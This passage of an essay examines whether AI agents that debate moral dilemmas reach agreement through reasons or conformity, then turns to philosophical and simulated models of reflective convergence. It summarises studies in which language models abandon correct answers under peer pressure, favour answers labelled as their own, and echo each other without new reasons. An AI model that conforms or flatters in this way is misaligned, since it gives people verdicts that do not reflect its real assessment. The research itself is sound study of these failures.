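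Similarity rose by 30% to 60% in debates that moved from disagreement to agreement. For Claude and Gemini, for example, it rose from 0.27 to 0.43. Similarity rose by only 6% to 17% in debates that never reached agreement.

The models may merely have been repeating each other's words. The failed debates are some evidence against this, because the models in them also read each other's explanations and were told to respond to them. If exposure were enough, similarity should have risen about as much in these debates as in the successful ones. The labelling model was also told to count only values used to determine fault and to ignore those mentioned only in replying to the other side.

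It is harder to rule out that a model might switch its verdict for any reason at all, then write the justification that usually goes with the new one. The overlap between Claude's and GPT-4.1's reasons scored 0.45 when they agreed after a debate, and averaged 0.48 across all the rounds in which they agreed. Most of those were first rounds, before either model had read the other's response. The gap was even smaller for the other two pairs. The models' reasons therefore overlapped no more when they agreed after discussion than when they agreed independently. We would expect this result whether the models had persuaded each other or had conformed and then justified their new verdicts.

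Two further experiments suggest that the stated values may not be doing much work. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to emphasise empathy and understanding, GPT-4.1 cited that value in 49% of its messages to Claude instead of 26%, but the length of debates and the rate of changed verdicts stayed largely the same. Changing the goal had a clearer effect. When the instructions treated consensus as equally important as correctness, the share of debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini that never reached agreement fell from 17.4% to 7.3%. The new instructions contained no reason to blame one party over another, so the extra agreements look like conformity. (For Claude and Gemini, failures rose slightly, from 11.5% to 12.9%, although more verdicts changed.)

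Even a model's first-round verdicts may differ from those it gives when asked alone. Gemini blamed only the other party in about 27% of dilemmas when asked alone, but in just over half when told that it was about to debate another model, before it had seen any opposing answer. About 54% of its verdicts were the same in both settings, compared with more than 84% for GPT-4.1.

### When copies of one model deliberate

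Claude and GPT-4.1 come from different companies, so each might learn something from the other. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) ruled this out by having each model talk to copies of itself. They tested GPT-4.1 and five open models: Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. Alone, a model rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to break a moral rule in order to do more good overall. In groups, two or three copies discussed the same decision for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a consensus and adjust their ratings if the arguments warranted it.

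The groups were more willing than single models to accept harm in *personal* dilemmas, where someone directly harms another person, such as by pushing one man to his death to save five. A group's odds of giving a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times a single model's. Ratings did not change significantly in *impersonal* dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves many. Pairs and triads shifted by similar amounts, and all six models moved in the same direction, though GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in triads.

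Copies of one model have the same training and are given the same dilemma, so they have no different evidence to share. Their first ratings differ only because language models generate text partly at random. If discussion only drew the copies together, one that started at 2 and one that started at 4 would both end near 3, and the average over many discussions would not change. The average rose, so something in the discussions must have favoured higher ratings.

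The shift could have come from good reasoning. Unlike Aumann's ideal agents, a language model hasn't already thought of everything that follows from its evidence, so one copy may notice a consideration that another missed. If the best arguments favour sacrificing one person to save five, copies that pool their arguments will rightly move toward that view. Discussion would then also have made the models more consistent, since many philosophers see no deep difference between pushing a man and flipping a switch.

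A less flattering explanation is that some arguments are easier to keep making. Models can always say more about the people who will be saved or the pressure on the person deciding, whereas the rule against killing takes one sentence to state. The tone also changed in groups. A program that classifies emotion in text labelled 39% of solo arguments as disgust, compared with 19% of group arguments. A second program labelled 12% of solo arguments as approval, compared with 33% of group arguments.

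Keshmirian and colleagues print one discussion in full. In the dilemma, an enemy doctor orders a parent to choose which of two children he will use in a fatal experiment, and will take both if the parent refuses. The copies take turns rating the act of choosing, and their ratings run 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, and then stay at 6. The early messages raise relevant points, such as the coercion and the chance to save one child. In the later ones, the copies mostly praise each other, repeat those points and discuss whether a higher score might be justified. The move from 5 to 6 doesn't seem to rest on any new reason. One transcript can't show whether this pattern is typical.

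The models' answers to a questionnaire don't suggest that they had simply become utilitarians. An agent that had come to accept a utilitarian standard should score higher on both parts of utilitarian thinking that the questionnaire measures: willingness to harm some people for the benefit of others, and equal concern for everyone. Five of the six models accepted more harm after group discussion, but the results for equal concern are confusing. Keshmirian and colleagues report an overall increase, yet no individual model shows a significant one.

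Human groups show a similar shift towards accepting harm. One study that Keshmirian and colleagues cite attributes it to people becoming more sensitive to consequences when they decide together. The models had no such common pattern. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break rules when the gain was large, while Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some decisions with worse outcomes. Human discussion doesn't always favour the larger total. In another study that Keshmirian and colleagues cite, discussion moved people towards helping the worst off when dividing scarce resources, which is B's side of the argument.

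The comparison doesn't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of longer reflection, because a solo model wrote one argument while a group went through six rounds of them. A solo model that reconsidered its own answer six times might have shifted just as far.

Keshmirian and colleagues also asked the copies for a final, private rating after the discussion. They gave each copy the full transcript and told it that the other participants would not see its answer. This is close to the private test described earlier, since it removes the audience but keeps the arguments. They don't report whether the private ratings differed systematically from the public ones. In the printed example, the copies both finished at 6 publicly, then gave 7 and 6 privately. Neither retreated, so they weren't hiding doubts to please each other. But seeing the transcript may have kept their private ratings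 close to their public ones.

Suppose that A and B each hold a debate among copies of themselves before they meet, and both become more tolerant of harm. Their views might then be closer than they were before the debates, although neither agent has heard the other's case or learned anything about the world.

### Giving way to numbers

Conformity is easier to detect when the questions have known answers. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), 23 open-weight models answered questions alone, then answered again after hearing that several peers all preferred a different answer. When the peers were wrong, the models gave up a correct answer 22.8% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of the time when they had to recall a fact without options. Some of this may be reasonable, since a model that is unsure of a date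 has reason to listen to several others that agree. A model that never gave way would also ignore its peers when they were right, and the known remedies don't avoid this trade-off.

*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) separately counts how often an agent follows a majority to a better answer and how often it follows one to a worse answer. The first was associated with better group results and the second with worse, and a single instance could decide whether a group gained or lost from working together. To make the same count for a moral debate, researchers would first have to decide which verdicts are better.

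Experiments on moral dilemmas can still test how the number of opponents affects a model's answer. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) used 78 dilemmas with answers on a seven-point scale. For most models, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer, which can reveal a shift even when the stated answer stays the same. In one experiment, a model answered, read arguments from three copies of itself that the researchers had assigned to positions, and then answered again.

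Two small models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, lost confidence steadily as more copies opposed their original answer. The five more capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, became more confident in their original answer even when two of the three copies opposed it. Several gave way only when all three opposed it. In that case, the more capable models ended up assigning less than 50% probability to their original answer in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for the small models. Capability did not fully explain the difference, since GPT-5.4 lost about as much confidence against a united group as the two small models did, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini gained some.

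This result is consistent with a lone ally protecting a model from social pressure, as one does for people. But removing the ally also removes the only argument on the model's side, so a model that responds to the balance of arguments would behave in much the same way. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to keep all the arguments and change only how many agents endorse each one.

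Allies had a different effect in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), where each model faced seven peers. Small models seem to have followed the majority. They conformed 27.8% of the time with no allies and 29.2% with one, and the rate fell to 3.5% only with four allies, when most peers no longer gave the wrong answer. Large models conformed less with each additional ally, from 7.1% of the time with none to 0.2% with five.

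Another of Wang and Koch's experiments gives cleaner evidence of conformity, because it changed only who a view was attributed to, not the view itself. GPT-4o adopted a planted position 91% of the time when the prompt described it as the model's own earlier answer, 44% when it was described as the user's and 17% when it was described as another AI's. In five newer models, the gap between the model's "own" answer and another AI's was smaller, at 5 to 27 percentage points. A tendency to stick with answers labelled as its own may help explain why GPT-4.1 was so rigid in the parallel debates, where it could always see its earlier verdicts under its own name, though Wang and Koch didn't test that model.

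In the same study, models closed a larger share of the gap when the opposing view was closer to their own. They typically closed 30% to 50% of the gap when the opposing view was one or two points away on the scale, but only 7% to 24% when it was four or more points away. On a small set of factual questions, distance had no clear effect on three of the four models tested. If the pattern holds in longer discussions, talking will narrow small moral differences but leave large ones mostly unchanged, even when the distant view is correct.

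Agents built on one model may also drift back to that model's default opinion. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), agents started with different evidence and different stances, yet in roughly 65% to 76% of cases the majority view after discussion matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly. Some of these matches would occur by chance. But if two copies of one model were prompted to play A and B and settled on equal weights, an experimenter could not assume that A had won the argument, because the model's default might have been equal weights all along. The study also found that relevant facts can drop out of a discussion, so agents may reach a coherent conclusion after losing part of its factual basis.

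### Debate against voting

If discussion sways agents with so much besides good reasons, they might do better to skip it and vote independently. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two approaches on seven benchmarks with set answers. Five copies of a small model either voted immediately or debated for up to five rounds and then voted.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
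|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best debate format | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting accounted for most of the benefit of using several copies, and debate often threw some of it away.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model of belief. Each agent has an urn of balls, each marked with an answer, and draws one at random to decide what to say. After hearing everyone's answers, including its own, it adds one ball for each answer it heard. Suppose that five agents each start with ten balls, six of them marked with the correct answer. On average, three of the five answers will be correct, so an agent can expect to end the round with nine correct balls out of 15, which is still 60%. Luck will raise this share in some debates and lower it in others, but the average stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*.

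The result assumes that an agent's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as it is, and that agents learn only from the answers they hear, not from the arguments. Leaving out arguments may matter little, because the average accuracy of the real models stayed roughly flat from round to round.

In Keshmirian and colleagues' experiment, the average rating rose over the moral discussions. It would have stayed the same if the copies had only counted each other's ratings, so something besides counting affected them, whether good arguments or a bias in the conversation.

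Debate did have some successes. When the agents played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for voting. It also did slightly better than voting on the benchmark closest to a value judgment, predicting which reply people preferred. Llama's best debate format scored 54.0% there, and voting scored 49.7%. But both scores are close to chance, and 54.0% was the best of nine formats, so this is weak evidence that debate helps with values.

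Choi and colleagues made debate much more accurate by having each agent keep its answer once it was correct, which raised Qwen's average accuracy to between 82% and 84%. This method needs an answer key, which moral questions lack. As a practical substitute, they had agents keep answers that matched the majority. That usually helped on these benchmarks because the majority was more reliable than any single agent. In a moral dispute, it would just entrench the view that most agents started with.

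Voting also serves a different purpose when agents disagree in principle. A vote among copies of A identifies A's most common verdict. At p = 0.5, A and B would tie, and adding a third agent that sides with B would send the money to Q without giving A any reason to change its weight.

### When a machine writes the agreement

Language models have also drafted agreements for people. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test in *Science* of a system they called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several possible group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. The members then criticized the winning statement, and the machine produced a revised one.

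The 5,734 participants in Britain preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Their own views on the questions also moved closer together. A virtual citizens' assembly that reflected the make-up of the British population produced similar results.

Habermas would hardly have called this discourse. The participants wrote to the machine rather than to each other, so nobody had to answer anyone's challenge directly. They also didn't have to endorse the statement for the same reasons. A system that searches for wording everyone will accept is at particular risk of producing vague wording, which is often the easiest to accept.

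The format avoids two of the problems that affected the model debates. Everyone submits an opinion at the same time, so nobody speaks first. People also rate their own positions privately, so shifts in these ratings are better evidence that they changed their minds than a show of hands would be, though the change may not last or carry over to other questions.

*Narration-of-Thought* has since tried a similar cycle of drafting and revising with language-model agents that speak for different stakeholders. After three rounds of plain debate, only 6% of groups reached full consensus. A moderator's synthesis didn't bring full consensus either, because each agent wanted a different change. When the moderator then combined the changes into one proposal that the agents could only accept or reject, 78 of 82 groups (95.1%) agreed unanimously.

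Very little of this large increase can be moral persuasion, because the last step met nearly all the agents' demands and took away their chance to ask for more. A good mediator gets a compromise this way. Unlike a consensus figure alone, the record also shows which stakeholder refused in the four groups that still failed, and why.

### Tests that are still missing

The four tests from earlier can be set against the three studies of moral discussion among models:

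| Study | In private | After a change in bargaining power | In new cases | With a different first speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | Not run after a debate | Not run | Not run | Run; the outcome often changed |
| Keshmirian and colleagues | Ratings collected, but no comparison reported | Not run | Not run | Makes little sense for identical copies |
| Wang and Koch | Not run, though they varied who held a view | Not run | Not run | Not run |

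None of the three studies changed the models' bargaining power, partly because the models were judging strangers' quarrels and had no stake in the outcome. An experimenter could introduce a stake by letting one model file the final verdict alone after both have agreed on it. If that model then files its original view, it was only going along with the other model when it agreed.

Testing models on new dilemmas could help show whether a debate changed a model's moral standard or only its verdict on one case. Suppose GPT-4.1 convinces Claude that a narrator did nothing wrong because people are entitled to set their own boundaries. Claude should then give personal boundaries more weight in other quarrels. The experimenter could show Claude the arguments without the speakers' names, then ask about new dilemmas on which the two models would normally disagree. Claude would need to answer each one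 several times, because a model's verdicts vary a little when the same question is repeated. If its verdicts still followed its old pattern, the debate would have changed only its verdict on the original case.

Another gap is that newer models have replaced all three main models in the Reddit debates and all six in the study of copies. Sachdeva and van Nuenen say their results may not apply to newer models that reason at length before answering. Wang and Koch included more recent models in their July 2026 experiments but studied different questions, and nobody seems to have repeated either of the earlier studies with current models.

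The budget case would suit such a repeat because it gives a number to compare. If talking to B has really changed how much weight A gives the badly off, A will switch from P to Q at a probability below 2/3, including in budgets the two never discussed.

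## Whether reflection leads different agents to the same principles

Experiments with current models follow a discussion for only a few rounds. Philosophers have asked what principles A and B would end up with if they could think for as long as they liked, knew every relevant fact and made no mistakes. If all agents would then hold the same principles, A and B disagree only because they have lacked time or facts, or have made mistakes.

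### The argument for convergence

People who expect convergence usually rely on something like this argument:

1. Most moral disagreement comes from false beliefs or bad reasoning.
2. Ideal reflection would remove both.
3. Nothing else would keep agents disagreeing.
4. So agents who reflected ideally would agree.

If nearly every moral dispute that people have managed to explain came from a mistake, it is reasonable to expect that the unexplained ones did too.

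Some of the evidence for convergence is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that realists point to questions, such as slavery, that people once debated fiercely and now hardly debate. Other disputes may be only apparent. If one society accepts polygamy and another rejects it, they may share the same basic principles but apply them to different conditions. Derek Parfit suggested in 1984 that it was too early to give up on agreement among philosophers, because people had pursued ethics free of religious constraints for only a short time.

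Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that reflection would lead different agents to the same principles. He held that you have reason to do what you would want yourself to do if you were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes making their desires fit together. For example, someone who wants to help a neighbour, a colleague and a cousin in trouble might come to want to help anyone in trouble, because the general desire makes sense of the specific ones. They might then notice that this desire covers people they had been ignoring.

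Smith thought that when people argue about what there is reason to do, they assume they are discussing one subject, not reporting their separate wishes. Moral claims therefore presuppose that all fully rational agents would want the same things to happen in the same circumstances. He accepted that this might be false, in which case there would be no moral facts of the kind people ordinarily assume.

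If Smith is right, reflection would lead A and B to share a belief about the badly off and also to want the money to go to the same project.

### Coherent agents with terrible aims

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an "ideally coherent Caligula", a version of the Roman emperor whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula knows all the facts, including exactly how his victims feel. His desires are consistent, and he makes no errors in working out how to satisfy them. Asking him to make his desires more systematic would not change them, because one basic desire already explains all the others.

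If such an agent is possible, then a moral disagreement can persist even when neither side has false beliefs or reasons badly. Sharon Street accepts that he would have reason to torture people, because she thinks an agent's reasons depend on its own values. She finds this less disturbing than it sounds, because he would have to be very unlike any human being. Parfit imagined a man who does not care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. Street also sees no mistake in that choice if the man's values are fully coherent.

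Smith could answer that a Caligula who deliberated properly would find he had no justification for his aim, but it is hard to say which step he would have got wrong. A realist might say that he has missed the fact that suffering is bad. That may be true, but if the relevant facts include moral facts, then agents who know all of them agree about morality by definition, which makes the argument for convergence much less interesting. We would still have no reason to think that reflection could lead Caligula to those facts.

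William Tolhurst argued in 1987 that for any moral claim someone accepts, there could be another person with the same non-moral beliefs and equal reasoning skill who rejects it. He thought the best way to resist this argument was to say that people have a special ability to detect moral truth, and that one of the two might be better at it. Anyone who says this would have to explain how the ability works, and Tolhurst left open whether moral realists could do so.

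Doris and Plakias rely on a real example, the Southern culture of honour, rather than an imaginary one like Caligula. Cohen and Nisbett traced this culture to settlers whose ancestors had herded animals in places such as Scotland, where a reputation for violence deterred thieves. Whether reflection would end the disagreement between Southerners and Northerners about answering insults with violence depends on what people now value. If a Southerner does it because he thinks it keeps his property safe, it should matter to him that he has no cattle for thieves to steal. But he may value honour for its own sake and think that a man loses it by letting an insult pass. Learning where that attitude came from would not show that it is wrong, and his Northern critic's attitude has a history too.

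We can stipulate that the imaginary Caligula has made no errors, but not that anyone like him exists. The Southerners are real, but nobody knows what they would think after ideal reflection.

### How widely agents might converge

If even one fully rational Caligula is possible, then not all fully rational agents would agree. All humans might still agree, since they share an evolutionary history and much of their psychology. AI agents are a harder case, because a developer could train one to have aims no human has ever had.

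The computer scientist Wei Dai, in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, sets out possibilities that differ in how far agreement would extend:

- There are facts about what one should prefer, and species that build civilisations across galaxies tend to discover them. Most intelligent beings therefore end up with similar preferences.
- There are such facts, and most intelligent beings can discover them and find them motivating, but only with part of their minds. They share some values and differ in others.
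- There are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about the right way to turn confused feelings and intuitions into consistent preferences.
- There are no facts of that kind either, but each person's reflection leads that person to one settled set of values.
- Reflection has no settled result even for one person, because it depends on accidents such as the order in which they meet the arguments.
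- There are no facts even about what is rational.

A and B can count on reaching a shared morality, whatever their developers trained them to value, only if there are facts about what everyone should value. If there is only a correct way to make intuitions consistent, A and B could both follow it perfectly and still disagree about how much weight to give the badly off, because they started with different intuitions.

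A reader of Wei Dai's post points out that beings might share preferences for reasons other than moral truth, such as having evolved in similar ways. Even agreement across the whole universe would then be little evidence of moral truth.

Beings might also merge their preferences in a bargain. The forum post *How does one tell apart results in ethics and decision* explains that Wei Dai's list excludes this because the list concerns what agents should value. The post also describes two hypothetical AIs that decide, for different reasons, not to occupy many star systems. An observer who saw only the decision could easily mistake this agreement for shared values.

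### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

Any of these possibilities is hard to test without saying what ideal reflection involves. Many philosophers would describe it as the search for a *reflective equilibrium*, a term Rawls introduced for an idea he shared with Nelson Goodman. You start with judgments about particular cases and look for principles that fit them. If a principle conflicts with a judgment, you revise one or the other, and continue until your principles and judgments fit together.

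This description is vague about what counts as fitting and which side should give way. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned it into a model that a computer can run. A topic is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, together with the logical links between them. An agent's *commitments* are the sentences it accepts, and its *theory* is a consistent set of principles from the same list. The model scores each combination of commitments, C, and theory, T, on three aims:

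- *Account* measures how closely the commitments match what the theory implies.
- *Systematicity* measures how much the theory implies from how few principles.
- *Faithfulness* measures how well the agent has kept to its initial commitments, C₀.

The overall score is a weighted sum:

Z = α_A × account(C, T) + α_S × systematicity(T) + α_F × faithfulness(C, C₀)

The three weights add up to 1. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues use 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

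The agent first keeps its commitments fixed and chooses the theory that gives the highest score. It then keeps that theory fixed and chooses the commitments that give the highest score. It repeats both steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change, picking at random whenever options tie. The process always ends because the score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations.

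Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with some well-known cases about killing one person to save five. An agent starts with three commitments:

- A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five.
- A bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.

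One available principle is that you must let five people die if saving them requires killing another person. It supports the judgments about the judge and the man, but contradicts the one about diverting the trolley. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the agent adopts the principle and changes its mind about diverting the trolley. Its judgments are now slightly less faithful to the ones it started with, but one simple principle matches them all. An agent that gave more weight to its initial judgments might have kept all three and looked for a more complicated theory.

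The model also shows how one agent can reach either of two equally good outcomes. In another example, Beisbart and colleagues give an agent five commitments and two rival principles. Each principle implies three of the commitments and contradicts one. The two principles score equally well, so even when the agent follows the method perfectly, a random choice determines which principle it ends up with and which of its original commitments it gives up.

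In a test with 500 random sets of initial commitments, 95% of runs reached the highest score possible from their starting point. In about three-quarters of those, the theory also matched the commitments exactly, which Beisbart and colleagues call a full equilibrium.

The score doesn't measure how good an agent's morality is. The ideally coherent Caligula would score very high if all his judgments already fit his one principle, because that principle has many implications and he would have nothing to give up.

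### What happens when agents reflect alone

Freivogel used the model to test whether reflection leads different agents to agree. He generated 13,000 random sets of logical links among seven sentences with no content, and gave each set two random collections of initial commitments, for a total of 26,000 starting points. The process could reach at least one full equilibrium from 13,621 of these. He compared only those, arguing that it would be unfair to blame the method for imperfect results.

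From 77% of these starting points, an agent could reach only one full equilibrium. From the others, a tie could lead it to different equilibria. Among the 2,444 pairs of agents that had different commitments and exactly one full equilibrium each, only 27% reached the same one.

Freivogel also used a less demanding measure, which counts two sets of commitments as compatible if one agent could hold them all without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% before reflection to 31% afterwards, and average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.46 to 0.57. Compatible agents may still have different views, since one may have no opinion about something the other accepts.

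Freivogel thinks the preference for systematic theories explains the increase. Few theories derive many conclusions from a few principles, so agents that want such a theory have fewer to choose from. The share of compatible pairs rose from 18% to 57% when systematicity had a weight of 0.55, but only from 13% to 23% when it had a weight of 0.10.

The agents therefore agree more in part because they all prefer simple theories. This is a good reason to agree if simplicity is a guide to moral truth, but if the preference is only a shared taste, it would bring them together whether or not they were right. A, who counts all welfare equally, has the simpler theory, but B can reasonably ask why that should count in A's favour.

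Some critics worry that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. To check this, Freivogel ran the model from all 2,186 possible sets of initial commitments in each of 30 random structures. In a typical structure, 870 of these starting points led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different full equilibria, so reflection ruled out most combinations of views. It didn't rule out any single view, because in every structure each sentence appeared in some full equilibrium and its negation appeared in another.

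Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a different model. In their simulations, ten agents each sort 32 cases by whether they fall under a principle. Each case has five yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a model case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. The agents have intuitions about some cases. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, an agent can ignore the intuition, put the case aside, choose a new model case or change the limit. The agents take cases one at a time and never reverse a verdict.

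A simplified example with four features shows how agents like these can come to disagree. Suppose two agents are considering when it is acceptable to break a promise. They share a model case in which someone freely made a promise, circumstances have changed, keeping it would now be burdensome, and breaking it would hurt nobody much. They allow other cases to differ from this one in a single feature.

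They then consider a promise made under pressure that would be easy to keep. Both feel that breaking it is acceptable, although it differs from the model case in these two features. One agent changes its model case to a promise made under pressure. The other changes its own to a freely made promise that would be easy to keep. Each can now accept the new case.

The agents next consider a promise that was made under pressure and is burdensome to keep. Breaking it would do little harm, but circumstances have not changed since it was made. This case differs from one agent's model case in one feature and from the other's in three, so the agents now disagree. Yet they started with the same principle, had the same intuition and made equally reasonable adjustments.

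In the simulations, the ten agents ended up with close to ten different principles unless they had a great deal in common. Agents that started from the same principle diverged less, but they still drifted apart. They drifted further when they had intuitions about more cases, because each conflict was another chance to adjust in different ways.

The agents converged well only when they shared almost everything: their starting principle, their habits for handling conflicts, their view of which features mattered most, the proportion of cases they had intuitions about and the order in which they considered cases. Even then, convergence was not guaranteed. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also gave the agents more orderly intuitions, so that all the cases that seemed acceptable shared a key feature. This helped when the agents had intuitions about very few cases, but made no noticeable difference once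 their intuitions covered 10% of cases.

Courts limit this kind of drift by following precedent. Two agents could do the same by treating any verdict either reaches as binding on both. They would stay closer together, but partly because they had agreed to defer to each other.

### Agreement on one shared principle

Perhaps agents with different moral outlooks could at least agree about justice. Rawls hoped for this kind of agreement, which he called an overlapping consensus. In the ideal version, *full reflective equilibrium*, every citizen has considered the alternatives and reached an equilibrium that includes the same political conception of justice. *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies* (Lohse 2024) uses a version of Beisbart and colleagues' model to study when such agreement is likely. The agents in this version change only one sentence at a time, which is closer to what people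 can manage.

Each simulated society had four moral outlooks, twelve everyday moral judgments and one political conception. Citizens started with random everyday judgments. Lohse varied how the outlooks related to the political conception and ran the process 70,000 times. On average, citizens accepted the conception in 34.7% of runs. The figure was 74.5% when all four outlooks implied the conception, and zero when all four contradicted it or none had any connection to it.

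Even 74.5% is some way from a consensus. If ten citizens each had a 74.5% chance of accepting the conception, independently of one another, all ten would accept it only about 5% of the time. Unanimity should be somewhat more common than that, because citizens of one society face the same arguments and their conclusions would not be fully independent.

These results fit Rawls's assumption that each outlook has to support the conception, not merely be compatible with it. But the design nearly guarantees that neutral outlooks will fail. The conception has no direct link to the everyday judgments, so an agent can have a reason to accept it only through one of the outlooks. Lohse suggests adding judgments about political matters that would support the conception directly. A citizen might then accept it for its own sake, even if their outlook doesn't address politics.

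### Why the simulations seem to disagree

Freivogel emphasises that reflection increases agreement, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter emphasise that agents rarely end up in the same place. Much of the difference comes from where the agents start. Freivogel's pairs begin with random commitments, mostly far apart, and move somewhat closer together. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's main simulations, the agents begin with the same principle, so they can only stay together or separate. A method with a limited number of good endpoints can easily both bring distant agents closer and separate agents who start together. Freivogel's results also include some separation, since 23% of the starting points that led to any full equilibrium could lead to more than one.

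The agents also reflect differently. Freivogel's agents can see the whole topic at once and take back any commitment, and they prefer systematic theories. The ten agents in the other model see one case at a time, cannot take back a verdict and have no preference for simple principles, so early accidents have lasting effects.

Their standards for agreement also differ. Freivogel gives credit for partial agreement between two agents, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter mainly count how many different principles a group of ten agents ends up with. This explains only part of the contrast, because Baumgaertner and Lassiter also checked how much the agents' principles overlapped and found that they usually did not overlap much.

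None of these percentages should be treated as an estimate of how often real agents would converge. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) tested Beisbart and colleagues' model and three variants under a wide range of settings. It drew no general conclusion about how well the models perform, because the results depended so heavily on details such as the number of sentences and the weights.

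The simulations provide evidence against the claim that only error can sustain disagreement. Their agents can have the same information, apply the method without mistakes and still disagree, either because they began with different commitments or because they resolved a tie differently. A realist could fairly reply that the models leave out whatever gives people access to moral truth, but would then have to explain what that is.

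The agents in all three studies also reflect alone. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who told each other their principles and verdicts would converge more quickly and reliably. They may be right, but in the experiments with language models, models that talk to each other also change their verdicts for reasons that have little to do with the arguments.

### Reflection with far more time and power

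Advanced AI could let people reflect for far longer than any philosopher has. In Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think it is unlikely, even under reasonably good conditions, that most people with power would then come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. They call such an outcome "widespread, accurate, motivational convergence".

The motivation they have in mind is a desire to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone can help the poor, and believe that this is best, without having that desire. The test is whether that person would change course if they learned that something else was better.

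MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the many things people today seem to agree are valuable, such as health, wealth and freedom, are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both favour curing diseases. If they had much greater power to shape lives, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly want anything, which the second might think worse than an ordinary life.

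Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the late nineteenth century, when the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to two walkers who leave the same spot. After 10 metres the walkers must still be close together, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. People who agree now may therefore disagree after much more reflection.

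Parfit drew a hopeful conclusion from a similar fact. He thought people had reflected too little for their present disagreements to show that they would never agree. The two arguments are compatible, because if people have barely begun to reflect, neither their agreement nor their disagreement is strong evidence of where they will end up.

The comparison with walkers is persuasive only if reflection has no common destination. If good arguments draw people towards the same view, people who start with different views will come to agree, as mathematicians do when they find a proof. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the walk only "partially random", so they can allow for some pull towards a shared view. They mainly argue that this pull would not be enough to produce agreement, whether or not moral realism is true.

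#### If realism is true

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if there is a moral truth independent of what people want, it would probably strike most people as weird or even alien. People might learn it and not care. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong necessarily gives you some motivation to avoid it. If it does, people may avoid learning truths that would require large sacrifices, much as they avoid lectures about how much to give to charity. If it does not, everyone could believe the truth without changing how they live.

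Better advice might not help, because politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to pursue it, not whether it is mistaken. Ordinary people may also refuse to act on the conclusions they would reach through ideal reflection. For example, someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that after many years of moral thought they would give the money to strangers instead, and still buy the present.

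Becoming richer might lead people to do good even when argument can't persuade them to. As people's wealth grows, they benefit less from each extra dollar they spend on themselves, so even a weak wish to do good might eventually direct most of their money. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this idea seriously but point out that some selfish desires have no limit, such as the desire to own more galaxies than a rival. Today's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which is roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

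The weakest step here is the claim that moral truth would seem alien. Under realism, the truth does not depend on what people want, but it could still be close to what they want. The abolition of slavery must have seemed outlandish to many people at first, but it is now common sense. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that such progress often happened because the victims could protest, strike and argue for themselves. Chickens cannot do this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

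Smith could instead reply that people are irrational by their own standards when they don't want what they believe they would want if they were fully rational. A fully rational agent would therefore be motivated by the moral truth once it believed it. This is a good answer for ideal agents, but MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about actual people, who may remain irrational in this way.

AI agents might be an exception, since their developers try to choose what motivates them. Anthropic hopes Claude would be motivated to follow a true, universal ethics if there is one, a motivation that MacAskill and Moorhouse think most people lack. If training could produce it, A and B could both be motivated by a moral truth that their owners didn't care about. But the owners might then prefer to use a different agent.

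#### If realism is false

If there is no independent moral truth, an agent could still treat as right whatever it would value after reflecting in the way it thinks best. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that different agents would then have little reason to reach exactly the same view, because ethics has too many free parameters.

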